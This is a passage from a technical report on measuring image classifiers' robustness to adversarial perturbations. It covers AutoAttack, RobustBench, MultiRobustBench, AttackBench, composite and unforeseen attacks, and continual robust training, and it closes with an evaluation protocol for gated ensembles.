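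The other reason is the loss itself. PGD normally uses cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. Suppose a network gives three classes logits of 10, 6 and 2, and the first class is correct. Its probability is about 98%. Multiplying all the logits by 100 changes none of the network's decisions, but the probability is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient becomes zero, and PGD has nothing to follow. Croce and Hein's alternative is the difference of logits ratio:

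−(correct class's logit − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

In the example this is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5, and it is still −0.5 after the multiplication.

AutoAttack runs four attacks on each image:

- APGD with cross-entropy
- APGD with a version of the ratio that pushes the image towards a chosen wrong class, repeated for the nine highest-scoring wrong classes
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that causes an error
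- Square, which tries up to 5,000 random changes and uses only the network's output scores

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The table shows why using varied attacks helps. It lists the accuracy, in percent, of four defended CIFAR-10 networks at an ℓ∞ radius of about 8/255, alongside the accuracy their designers had published.

| Designers of the network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, ratio | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Published |
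|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Chan and colleagues | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

On the adversarially trained network in the top row, the three gradient-based attacks give very similar results. Atzmon and colleagues' network has the problem with large logits, so APGD with cross-entropy barely affects it. Square does more damage to Xiao and colleagues' network than any gradient-based attack does, which is a typical sign of gradient masking.

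Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without a random component. It measured a lower accuracy than the published figure for 48 of them, and the gap was more than 10 points for 13. For the other network it measured 0.03 points more, but the published figure came from an attack with 180 restarts that needed far more computation. Networks with random components give a different gradient each time, so APGD averages 20 gradients at every step when attacking them.

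Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and don't claim that it finds every weakness.

### What RobustBench ranks

RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank more than 120 image classifiers, with separate rankings for ℓ∞ attacks, ℓ2 attacks and common corruptions. It has no ranking for ℓ1 attacks or for the union of several types. To keep a standard attack reliable, it accepts only models that give the same output every time, have usable gradients, and do not run an optimization procedure while making a prediction. A gate that selects a single specialist only partly meets the gradient condition, because its choice has no gradient.

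A standard attack can overstate robustness even within these limits, so RobustBench also accepts results from adaptive attacks and displays the lowest known accuracy. In April 2026, the top network in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking for ℓ∞ attacks had a robust accuracy of 73.71%. The second was a version of the same network with an added operation, MeanSparse, that makes its internal features sparser. This version's robust accuracy was 75.28% under AutoAttack, higher than the original network's, but an attack that replaced MeanSparse with a smooth substitute reduced it to 73.10%.

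### Why one radius is not enough

The ranking of defences can change with the attack radius. *Adversarial Frontiers*, published in July 2026, ran AutoAttack over a range of radii on 20 CIFAR-10 networks and 10 ImageNet networks. Under ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 networks moved at least five places in the ranking. Under ℓ∞ attacks on ImageNet, all ten moved at least two places.

The ranking of two defenses can change with the perturbation radius. Maini and colleagues trained a network against three norms. At the usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 58.9%, compared with 71.1% for an ℓ∞-trained network, but it was more accurate than that network at larger radii. A ranking at 0.5 would therefore mislead a defender who expects larger perturbations.

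Testing at several radii also exposes a defence that has been tuned to one of them. Accuracy might be high at 8/255 but collapse at 9/255, which a test at the standard radius of 8/255 alone would miss.

### MultiRobustBench and the competitiveness ratio

*MultiRobustBench* (2023) was an attempt to rank defences over many perturbation types and radii at once. It tested 16 CIFAR-10 networks against nine types at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks per network:

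- the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms
- two attacks that change the JPEG encoding of the image
- elastic attacks, which warp the image smoothly
- StAdv, which shifts individual pixels by small distances
- ReColor, which changes colours in a similar way across neighbouring pixels
- attacks limited by LPIPS, a measure of visual difference based on the internal responses of a trained network

Raw accuracies are hard to combine over such a list, because some attacks are much harder to resist than others. If one attack is so strong that even a specialist does no better than guessing, every defence will have a low union accuracy. The benchmark therefore compares each defence with a specialist, using the competitiveness ratio:

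100 × (defence's robust accuracy) / (specialist's robust accuracy)

A defence might score 40% against one attack, where the specialist scores 50%, and 6% against another, where the specialist scores 30%. Its ratios are then 80 and 20, so its average score is 50 and its worst-case score is 20. In the benchmark, each specialist figure is the mean score of three ResNet-18 networks trained on that attack, so a larger defended network can score above 100.

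The ratio corrects for difficulty but doesn't show the level of robustness. A defence with 4% accuracy scores 80 if the specialist reaches only 5%. The worst-case score considers one attack at a time, so it isn't a union accuracy.

The table shows the top three networks in each of the two rankings in 2023.

| Ranking | Trained against | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
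| Average | Three norms, with extra data | 88.87 | 67.76 |
| Average | ℓ2 only, with a million synthetic images | 91.79 | 65.44 |
| Average | Three norms | 81.45 | 63.54 |
| Worst case | LPIPS, with a penalty on varying outputs | 72.47 | 3.30 |
| Worst case | LPIPS | 71.58 | 3.04 |
| Worst case | Random changes, no attacks | 72.14 | 2.47 |

The worst-case scores are extremely low. Since a specialist's accuracy can't exceed 100%, a score of 3.30 means that at least one attack cut the defence's accuracy to 3.3% or less, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. This is partly because the attacks are so strong, with radii of up to 2.5 for ℓ2, five times the usual value, and up to 0.1 for ℓ∞, more than three times the usual value. A defender can't tell from the score alone whether the failure occurred at such an extreme radius.

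It matters that the specialists still resisted the attacks on which the defences failed. Attacks that move pixels were generally the hardest for the defences. The best average score was 38.5 over the 20 elastic strengths and 50.4 over the StAdv strengths.

The top three networks in the worst-case ranking were fourth to sixth in the average ranking, and had the three lowest accuracies on unaltered images of all 16.

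### The stability constant

MultiRobustBench's other measure, the stability constant, is meant to detect sudden drops in robustness. It compares attacks that the defence trained on with attacks of similar strength, where an attack's strength s is the specialist's error rate. For every such pair P₁ and P₂ whose strengths differ by at most three percentage points, it computes

|accuracy under P₁ − accuracy under P₂| / |s(P₁) − s(P₂)|

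and keeps the largest value. Suppose the specialists have error rates of 40% and 42%, and the defence's accuracy is 55% under one attack and 15% under the other. The ratio is 40/2 = 20, so the defence loses 20 points of accuracy for each point of added difficulty.

The published values are much larger, at 1,901 for the network with the best average score and 4,947 for the one with the best worst-case score. Accuracy can't change by more than 100 points, so a value of 1,901 requires two attacks whose strengths differ by no more than 100/1,901, or about 0.05 points. Differences that small are probably well within the variation between training runs. A near-tie between two specialists can therefore determine the constant, so I would not rely much on it.

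 The leaderboard's own page advises using it only to compare defences trained on the same perturbation types.

### Model size, training length and extra data

*MultiRobustBench* also reports how three common design choices affect these scores, using networks trained on LPIPS attacks.

The smaller networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, generally had higher scores and higher accuracy on unaltered images than ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. Larger networks usually help against a single norm, so here they probably fit the training attack too closely and generalize less well to the other eight types.

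Longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score. Elastic attacks caused the decline, since the worst-case score rose for every other type. Without separate results for each type, a defender could easily conclude that longer training helped or hurt against all of them.

Adding a million synthetic images raised the average score to 69.14, above the leaderboard's best of 67.76, and left the worst-case score about the same. However, these experiments used weaker norm attacks than the leaderboard, so the 69.14 may be too high for a direct comparison.

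### What the benchmark leaves out

MultiRobustBench applies the same restrictions as RobustBench on randomness, gradients and optimization. To save time, it runs only two of AutoAttack's four attacks for the norms, APGD with the ratio and FAB. Both rely on gradients. It omits Square, which doesn't use gradients and which revealed the weakness of Xiao and colleagues' network. The benchmark could therefore overestimate the robustness of a quantized ensemble or one with an all-or-nothing gate.

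MultiRobustBench's rankings also omit fog, snow and ordinary rotations, which several of the specialist systems described earlier were built to handle. In December 2025, it still covered the same nine attack types and only CIFAR-10.

### Recording the smallest change that works

A tester can search for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify each image, instead of choosing a radius in advance. Robust accuracy at any radius is then the share of images whose smallest successful change is larger than that radius, so one search per image gives robust accuracy at every radius. Suppose five images have smallest changes of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1, where 0 means that the network gets the unaltered image wrong. Robust accuracy is 60% at a radius of 0.3, 40% at 0.5 and 20% at 1.0.

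The same records can give union accuracy for any combination of radii without new attacks, as long as every attack uses the same images. For example, an image might fail at an ℓ1 change of 9, an ℓ2 change of 0.6 or an ℓ∞ change of 10/255. It survives the usual ℓ2 and ℓ∞ radii of 0.5 and 8/255 but not the usual ℓ1 radius of 12, so it fails the union test. It would pass if the ℓ1 radius were 8.

The method also works for fog or rotation if the tester records the lowest fog strength or smallest rotation angle that causes an error. The resulting curve is only an upper limit on robustness, as it is for any attack.

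### Testing the attacks themselves

In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) measured how close different attacks come to the smallest known change that fools a network. They compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine networks. Each attack was allowed 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting both forward passes, which compute a prediction, and backward passes, which compute a gradient. They kept the best adversarial image found during each attack, whereas many implementations return only the last one.

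For each image, they took the smallest change that any of the attacks had found. These minimum values give a reference curve. An attack's score depends on how far the area under its own curve exceeds the area under the reference curve:

(B − A) / (B − A*)

A is the area under the attack's curve, and A* is the area under the reference curve. B, the area if no attack ever succeeded, is the accuracy on unaltered images multiplied by the radius at which the reference curve reaches zero. If B is 0.9, A is 0.4 and A* is 0.3, the score is (0.9 − 0.4)/(0.9 − 0.3), or about 83%. An attack scores 100% only if it finds the smallest known change for every image.

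On CIFAR-10, the best scores were 93.2% for ℓ1, 92.9% for ℓ2 and 97.6% for ℓ∞, each from a different attack. No attack reached 100%, which supports combining several. The most successful attacks usually reduced their step size during the search, as APGD does.

The same attack could perform very differently depending on the implementation. For ℓ1 attacks on CIFAR-10, the original version of APGD scored 90.9%, but the version in a popular library scored about 26%. The library's version made five random starts instead of one, so it used up its passes before it could try smaller radii. For ℓ∞ attacks on ImageNet, the original scored only 39.1%, compared with 97% for another library's version, which used the ratio loss by default instead of cross-entropy.

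A defender who picked the wrong library would have measured much higher robustness for the same network. A later summary, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), lists three recurring faults in robustness tests: unchecked reimplementations, inconsistent choices of networks and measures, and unequal computing budgets.

### Choosing a set of attacks for a fixed budget

*Adversarial Frontiers* combines attacks into sets that use a known number of passes per image. The procedure starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds an attack or gives more passes to one already in the set, choosing whichever improves the AttackBench score most per extra pass. It stops when it reaches the budget or nothing improves the score. It records the sets it has built within 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image, so each larger set extends the one before.

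The sets were chosen on 17 defended networks and tested on 13 others. The table compares the largest set with AutoAttack on those 13.

| Result | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks where the set matched or beat AutoAttack over the whole curve | 13 | 12 | 10 |
| Networks where it did so at the standard radius | 10 | 13 | 5 |
| Mean robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack, in points | 0.6 lower | 1.5 lower | 0.2 higher |

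Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. AutoAttack is still slightly better than the other attack on the ℓ∞ test that most papers report, but it is easier to improve on under ℓ2. For one ImageNet network at an ℓ2 radius of 3, accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the other attack. The comparison over the whole curve is less exact because AutoAttack tests one radius at a time, so its curve was interpolated from about ten points.

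*Adversarial Frontiers* also ranks defences by the area under their curves. The reference for this ranking is an imaginary defence that is as robust on each image as the best tested network for that image. The table gives the ranks of four of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks. The ℓ0 norm counts how many values the attacker changes, however large the changes are.

| Network trained against | ℓ0 rank | ℓ1 rank | ℓ2 rank | ℓ∞ rank |
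|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |

The network that ranks first for ℓ∞ is in the bottom half for every other norm. These ranks don't isolate the effect of the training norm, since the networks also differ in size and training data.

The rankings have two limitations that matter for ensembles. They treat each norm separately, so they don't give union accuracy. All the attacks also use gradients, and *Adversarial Frontiers* warns that such attacks may not properly test defences with masked gradients or all-or-nothing components.

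### What proofs add

A certificate proves that no change within the radius can alter the prediction, so the share of images that are both correctly classified and certified is a lower bound on robust accuracy. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound, because a failed attack doesn't prove that an image is safe.

The upper and lower limits on robust accuracy can be very close. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network designed for provable robustness at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. Its accuracy was 93.96% under AutoAttack, and its designers had proved that it would be at least 93.32% under any attack within that radius. That left 0.64% of the images, 64 out of 10,000, undecided. On harder datasets the gap has been much wider. In 2020, provable defences were not yet competitive with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large radii.

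An image counts towards certified union accuracy only if it has a robustness proof for every norm considered. The training method CURE aims for such guarantees. In a gated system, the proof must also cover the gate. It could show either that no permitted change alters the gate's choice and the chosen specialist stays correct, or that every specialist the gate might choose stays correct. Certifying the specialists separately is not enough, because an attacker may change the image so that the gate sends it to a specialist that has no certificate for it.

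### A protocol for a gated, compressed ensemble

No existing benchmark covers a system with a gate, several specialists and compressed weights. The following steps combine the methods above with the lessons from the failed ensemble defences.

1. Attack the whole system end to end. Replace the gate's all-or-nothing choice, any stopping rule and any rounding with smooth substitutes while computing gradients, then check each altered image on the real system. Run further attacks that push the gate towards the least suitable specialist. This catches attacks that never reach the gate, and specialists that look safe only because the test always sends them the right images.

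2. Include attacks that don't use gradients. Square needs only output scores, and a tester can try rotations and shifts one by one. If such an attack breaks images that survived the gradient-based attacks, the system probably masks its gradients.

3. Check that the attacks work. With an unlimited radius, an attack should succeed on every image. More steps should not leave accuracy much lower, and a multi-step attack should do at least as much damage as a single-step one. Running a second implementation of the main attack guards against the kind of library error that AttackBench found. These checks catch weak settings and faulty code.

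4. Use the same images for every attack, and record the result for each image. This catches impossible summaries, such as MoL's "All attack" accuracy, which was higher than its accuracy under one of the attacks. It also allows the tester to calculate union accuracy directly. With 1,000 images, the sampling error near 50% accuracy is about 1.6 points, so a one-point lead means little.

5. Report robust accuracy for each perturbation type, and union accuracy, at several radii. The separate figures catch a weak type that an average would hide. Union accuracy catches attacks that break different images, and the range of radii catches a lead that exists only at the standard setting. Choosing the radii before testing prevents the designer from picking the most favourable ones afterwards.

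6. Repeat the tests after compression. Compute new attacks on the compressed system, and also try the altered images that broke the original. The new attacks catch robustness lost through pruning or rounding. If the old images do more damage than the new ones, rounding has probably masked the gradients.

7. Compare the ensemble with a single network that has the same budget for weights, computation and training. This catches gains that come from size or extra training instead of from the specialists. Since larger networks did worse in some of MultiRobustBench's tests, the tester should try several sizes within the budget and choose the best on separate validation images. A smaller network that wins is still a fair baseline.

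The full protocol uses 12,000 passes per image for each norm, so testing 1,000 images against three norms takes 36 million passes. With soft weights, each pass runs every specialist. A tester can save time by starting with attacks that need few passes. More attacks can only lower the measured accuracy, so if the ensemble's union accuracy is already below the baseline's fully tested figure, the ensemble is less robust by this measure and the tester can skip the remaining attacks.

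## Does robustness extend to unforeseen and combined perturbations?

Union accuracy measures robustness to an attacker who uses one perturbation type per image, when the defender knows every type in advance. But an attacker can also mix types or use a new one. Mixing two norms does little extra damage, but adding a rotation or colour change to the noise can do much more. Most networks are also still weak against types they haven't trained on.

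### Splitting one budget between two types

Tramèr and Boneh studied an affine attacker, who splits a single budget between two perturbation types. The attacker picks a fraction β between 0 and 1, then applies the first type at up to β times its usual radius and the second at up to (1 − β) times its own. If the usual limits are 4/255 for ℓ∞ noise and 30° for rotation, an even split allows noise of up to 2/255 on an image rotated by up to 15°.

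Against a linear classifier, an attacker who mixes two norm-bounded changes provably does no better than one who uses the stronger change alone. Suppose the classifier's weighted sum has to shift by 10 to flip the decision, and the strongest ℓ∞ change shifts it by 8 and the strongest ℓ1 change by 9. A mixture that uses a fraction β of the full ℓ∞ change and 1 − β of the full ℓ1 change shifts the sum by at most 8β + 9(1 − β), which never exceeds 9, so the decision stays the same. The proof extends to networks that are linear throughout the permitted regions around each image.

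A nonlinear classifier can lose more robustness. One such classifier had a union error of at most 35% in the version of the toy problem with an ℓ∞ radius of 1.5η and an ℓ1 radius of 3. An affine attacker can use a third of the ℓ1 budget to move the strong feature from +1 or −1 to 0. That leaves two thirds of the ℓ∞ budget, or η, which is just enough to move the mean of every weak feature to 0. Inputs from the two classes then look the same, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

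An attack that mixes ℓ∞ noise with rotations and shifts is stronger than the union of the two attacks, even against linear classifiers. Theorem 4 shows this for the toy problem when the classifier gives every feature a positive weight and the strong feature the largest. This is partly because the spatial attack has diminishing returns. It hides the strong feature by swapping it with a weak feature that has a low value. The lowest of 49 weak features is on average about 2.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 25 is still about 2.0 below. Halving the spatial budget therefore reduces the spatial attack's effect by only about a tenth, and the attacker can also use half the noise budget.

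Tramèr and Boneh tested affine attacks on networks trained with MAX. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset and types | Union | Affine attack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ and rotation with shift | 83.8 | 62.6 | 21.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and rotation with shift | 65.7 | 56.0 | 9.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 3.1 |

The small drop for the two norms fits the idea that networks are nearly linear near an image. All three networks had trained only on unmixed attacks, so training on mixtures might reduce the drops.

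Combined perturbations could be a particular problem for a gate that selects one specialist, because there may be no suitable specialist to select. If an image is rotated and also has ℓ∞ noise, the black areas left by the rotation could lead the gate to choose the rotation specialist, but Tramèr and Boneh's rotation specialist had 0.0% accuracy against ℓ∞ noise.

### Several full-strength changes in sequence

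Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, studied a stronger attacker, who applies several changes one after another, each with its own full budget. Their composite attack can change an image's hue, saturation, brightness and contrast, rotate it, and add ℓ∞ noise.

The order of these changes matters. If a pixel has a value of 0.5, adding 0.2 for brightness and then multiplying by 1.3 for contrast gives 0.91, while the reverse order gives 0.85. Six changes have 720 possible orders, too many to try for every image. The attack learns a table of weights for how well each change suits each position. It blends the candidate changes according to these weights, adjusts the weights using the gradient of the loss, and then converts the table into a definite order. It also uses gradients to tune the size of each change, such as the rotation angle. Compared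 with random orders, learned orders raised the attack's success rate by an average of 9% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on ImageNet.

Generalized adversarial training (GAT) fine-tunes an ℓ∞-trained network on these composite attacks. The table shows the percent accuracy of ResNet-50 networks under attacks with learned orders. "Five changes" means every perturbation except the ℓ∞ noise.

| Training | CIFAR-10: unaltered | Five changes | All six | ImageNet: unaltered | Five changes | All six |
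|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 44.2 | 0.0 | 76.1 | 20.6 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ attacks | 87.0 | 21.3 | 3.7 | 62.4 | 9.0 | 2.8 |
| GAT | 82.3 | 66.0 | 18.8 | 60.0 | 38.9 | 11.8 |

Training on ℓ∞ attacks alone halved accuracy against the other five changes. GAT was much better than either alternative, but an attacker who used all six changes still fooled it on over 80% of images. When GAT's training also used learned orders, its CIFAR-10 accuracy under all six changes rose from 18.8% to 21.8%.

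### Attacks that the defender never trained on

Kang and colleagues designed ImageNet-UA, a benchmark for unforeseen attacks. The original 2019 version uses ℓ1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor attacks, and they ask defenders not to train on any of them. The score for each attack compares the defence's total accuracy over six strengths with that of networks trained on that attack. MultiRobustBench's competitiveness ratio makes a similar comparison.

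On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, increasing the ℓ∞ training radius from 4 to 32 brightness steps raised the score against ℓ∞ attacks from 72.1 to 88.1 but lowered the mean score on the six unforeseen attacks from 42.3 to 31.8. Training on ℓ2 attacks gave a best mean of 50.7. Training on ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together took twice the computation and reached only 50.9. Adding a known attack type to training therefore doesn't necessarily help against unknown ones.

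*Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2024) expanded the benchmark with eighteen new attacks. The benchmark's main score is now the mean accuracy over eight of the attacks. The table gives results, in percent, from Kang and colleagues' 2023 draft of the new version. This report adds the lowest of the eight accuracies to the table because union accuracy can't exceed it.

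| ImageNet network | Unaltered images | Mean of eight attacks | Lowest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ attacks | 54.5 | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 attacks | 56.1 | 13.9 | 0.3 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3 | 19.2 | 0.0 |
| ViT-base, ℓ∞ attacks | 76.8 | 25.8 | 8.1 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, no adversarial training | 86.1 | 27.7 | 14.2 |

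Large modern networks did well on average even without adversarial training, which suggests that better general-purpose features help against unforeseen attacks. But they also had serious weaknesses that the average doesn't show. ConvNeXt-V2-large beat both adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks on the mean score, yet its accuracy was 0.0% against the JPEG attack and against ordinary ℓ∞ noise.

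### Robustness within families of transformations

Robustness transfers better between similar perturbation types. In *Beyond Lp Norms* (2021), Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang studied 24 physical transformations in five groups: geometric changes, noise, blur, photometric changes and weather. Their attack tries 50 random settings of a transformation on each image and keeps the most damaging one, rather than following gradients, which work poorly on such uneven losses.

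Their defence applies one random transformation to each training image, without searching for a damaging one. In a test on a 10-class subset of ImageNet, this worked about as well as training on the worst of ten random settings, with a sixth of the computation.

Training a ResNet-50 with all 24 transformations raised its average robust accuracy on ImageNet from 21.4% to 50.0% and its accuracy on unaltered images from 68.4% to 71.8%. The undefended network was trained without any data augmentation, so part of the gain may come from more varied training images. The robust accuracies are averages, not union accuracies.

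None of those 24 attacks was unforeseen. To measure how well robustness transfers, Sehwag and colleagues trained networks on one transformation at a time. On ImageNet, accuracy against other transformations in the same group rose by an average of 6 to 20 percentage points, depending on the group. Accuracy against transformations in other groups fell by an average of 0.25 points, so a defender needs training examples from each group.

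Norm-bounded noise is another such family. On the 10-class subset, a network trained on all the physical transformations had 0% accuracy against ℓ∞ noise of 2/255. Adding ℓ∞ attacks to the training mix raised this to 64% and lowered accuracy against the physical transformations by only 1 to 5 points.

### Training on a learned distance

A defender could try to cover many families at once by training against every change that people would barely notice. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, approximated this set with LPIPS, the measure of visual difference that MultiRobustBench also uses. If φ(x) is the list of a trained network's normalized responses to image x from every layer, the distance is

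d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

Their method, perceptual adversarial training (PAT), trains on the most damaging images within a chosen distance ε. Keeping an image exactly within this limit is difficult, so the attack maximizes

L(x′) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

where L measures how wrong the classifier is and λ sets the penalty for exceeding the limit.

In an experiment with online participants, the average LPIPS distance of an attack correlated strongly (0.94) with how often people noticed a difference. Noise, warping and recolouring that were about equally visible also had similar LPIPS distances, but widely different ℓp distances. A single LPIPS limit can therefore cover all of these types at moderate strength.

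The table gives accuracies, in percent, for ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10. Union accuracy covers ℓ∞ at 8/255, ℓ2 at 1, StAdv (which shifts pixels slightly) and recolouring. PAT training used none of these four types, while MAX training used all of them. The last column gives accuracy under a strong attack limited by LPIPS.

| Training | Unaltered images | ℓ∞ | StAdv | Union | LPIPS attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
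| ℓ∞ attacks | 86.8 | 49.0 | 4.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| MAX | 84.0 | 25.7 | 40.0 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
| PAT, LPIPS from the network itself | 82.4 | 30.2 | 46.4 | 21.9 | 2.1 |
| PAT, LPIPS from AlexNet | 71.6 | 28.7 | 64.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |

PAT matched or beat MAX on union accuracy in about a quarter of the training time. On the 100-class ImageNet subset, its union accuracy over five perturbation types was 32.5%, compared with 12.3% for the best network trained on only one of them.

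These types were only partly unforeseen, though. Most images vulnerable to ℓ2 or StAdv attacks were also vulnerable to the LPIPS attack, so PAT had effectively trained on a broader version of the test. PAT networks scored only 2.5% against Hsiung and colleagues' six-part composite attack. LPIPS-trained networks led MultiRobustBench's worst-case ranking, but scored only about 3 out of 100.

### Penalizing variation

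Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, kept the training attack narrow and added a penalty. Their variation regularization measures how far apart an attacker can push a network's outputs:

V = the mean over images of max ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂

Here h gives the network's outputs (its logits in most experiments), and x′ and x″ are any two permitted versions of the same image. Training minimizes the usual adversarial loss plus λ · V.

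When an attacker's options expand from the trained region S to a larger region T, the loss provably rises by at most a constant times the variation over T. The defender can measure variation only over S, so this bound helps only if low variation over S implies low variation over T. For a linear network, doubling an ℓ2 radius exactly doubles the variation. There is no such proof for nonlinear networks, but measurements on 315 saved versions of ResNet-18 networks showed a similar relationship between norms.

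On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised the union accuracy of an ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 from 2.5% to 12.6% across ℓ2, StAdv, recolouring and larger ℓ∞ attacks. Accuracy against the original ℓ∞ attack also rose slightly, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 82.8% to 72.9%. An ℓ2-trained network had a similar gain in union accuracy, from 0.3% to 11.8%, but its accuracy on unaltered images fell by only 3.3 points.

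Dai and colleagues also added the penalty to PAT with AlexNet. The penalty helped mainly against the LPIPS attack, a stronger version of the attack PAT trains on, raising accuracy from 9.8% to 30.8%. Union accuracy over the four other types rose only from 27.8% to 28.8%.

### Adding perturbation types after deployment

A defender can also update a network when someone discovers a new attack. In a 2024 position paper, Dai and colleagues called the goal of such updates continual adaptive robustness. Lower robustness is acceptable during a grace period after each discovery, but the network must then resist both old and new attacks.

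*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) tested a method for this. It trains a network on one attack type, then fine-tunes it for ten passes whenever a new type appears. Both stages add a penalty on the distance an attack can move the logits from those of the unaltered image:

λ · the mean over images of max ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂

Variation is always between one and two times this distance. A theorem motivates the penalty by showing that the gap between a network's losses under two attacks is at most a constant times the sum of the distances for the two attacks, plus a statistical error. If the attacks can move the logits by 0.3 and 0.5 on average and the constant is 1, the losses can differ by at most 0.8 plus the statistical error.

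The main experiment trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 attacks, then added StAdv, ℓ∞ and recolouring in turn. The table gives union accuracy in percent over the attack types known at each stage. "E-AT sampling" means choosing among all known types according to their recent losses.

| Fine-tuning method | After StAdv | After ℓ∞ | After recolouring | Hours for updates | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
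| Newest type only | 41.1 | 8.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 16.1 |
| Newest type only, with penalty | 55.0 | 36.7 | 19.2 | 10.7 | 27.9 |
| E-AT sampling | 48.1 | 29.0 | 29.4 | 7.0 | 15.7 |
| E-AT sampling, with penalty | 55.8 | 35.7 | 34.9 | 9.7 | 26.9 |
| MAX | 51.3 | 35.2 | 36.0 | 18.1 | 26.8 |

Fine-tuning only on the newest attack type made the model lose robustness to earlier types. Accuracy against StAdv fell from 54.5% to 11.2% after fine-tuning on ℓ∞ attacks, and to 3.9% after fine-tuning on recolouring attacks. With E-AT sampling and the penalty, StAdv accuracy fell only from 65.1% to 58.5%, and accuracy against the original ℓ2 attack ended at 68.1%, less than two percentage points below its starting value. Continuing to train on old attacks matters as much as the penalty, since the penalty alone left a final union accuracy of 19.2%.

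MAX reached a slightly higher final union accuracy than E-AT sampling with the penalty, in the same total time. The penalty doubles the length of the initial training and makes each update somewhat slower, but updates still took about half as long as with MAX, which is useful when the grace period is short. Training from scratch with MAX on all four types reached 37.4% in 61 hours. Training from scratch also did better than updating on CIFAR-100 and a 10-class ImageNet subset.

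### Updating one network or adding a specialist

In a gated system, the defender can train a specialist for a new perturbation type and leave the old specialists unchanged. Each old specialist then stays as robust as before when tested alone, but the whole system can become less robust. The gate has to learn to recognize the new type without forgetting the old ones, so its training must still include old attacks. The new specialist also adds one more wrong choice that an attacker can steer the gate towards.

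The evidence that updating a single network preserves older robustness is fairly direct, because the 2025 experiment measured every attack type after each update. For gated systems, Xu and colleagues' results with MoRE give some indirect evidence, since they compare two finished systems rather than one system before and after an update. The version with fog and snow specialists scored 45.5% under the DeepFool ℓ∞ attack, compared with 50.6% for the version without them. The corresponding MAX networks differed by only about one point. Adding specialists may therefore weaken older robustness even though most of each old specialist's weights stay frozen.

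A new specialist also offers no protection until the defender has trained it, but a penalty in the initial training can help until then. In the 2025 experiment, the penalty raised the ℓ2-trained network's accuracy against StAdv from 2.1% to 48.2% before the network had trained on any StAdv images. That test used a gradient-based attack, so a gradient-free attack is needed to check whether the gain is partly due to gradient masking. Protection against a wider range of attacks was still poor, as union accuracy over twelve attack types rose only from 0.1% to 5.9% with a weaker penalty.
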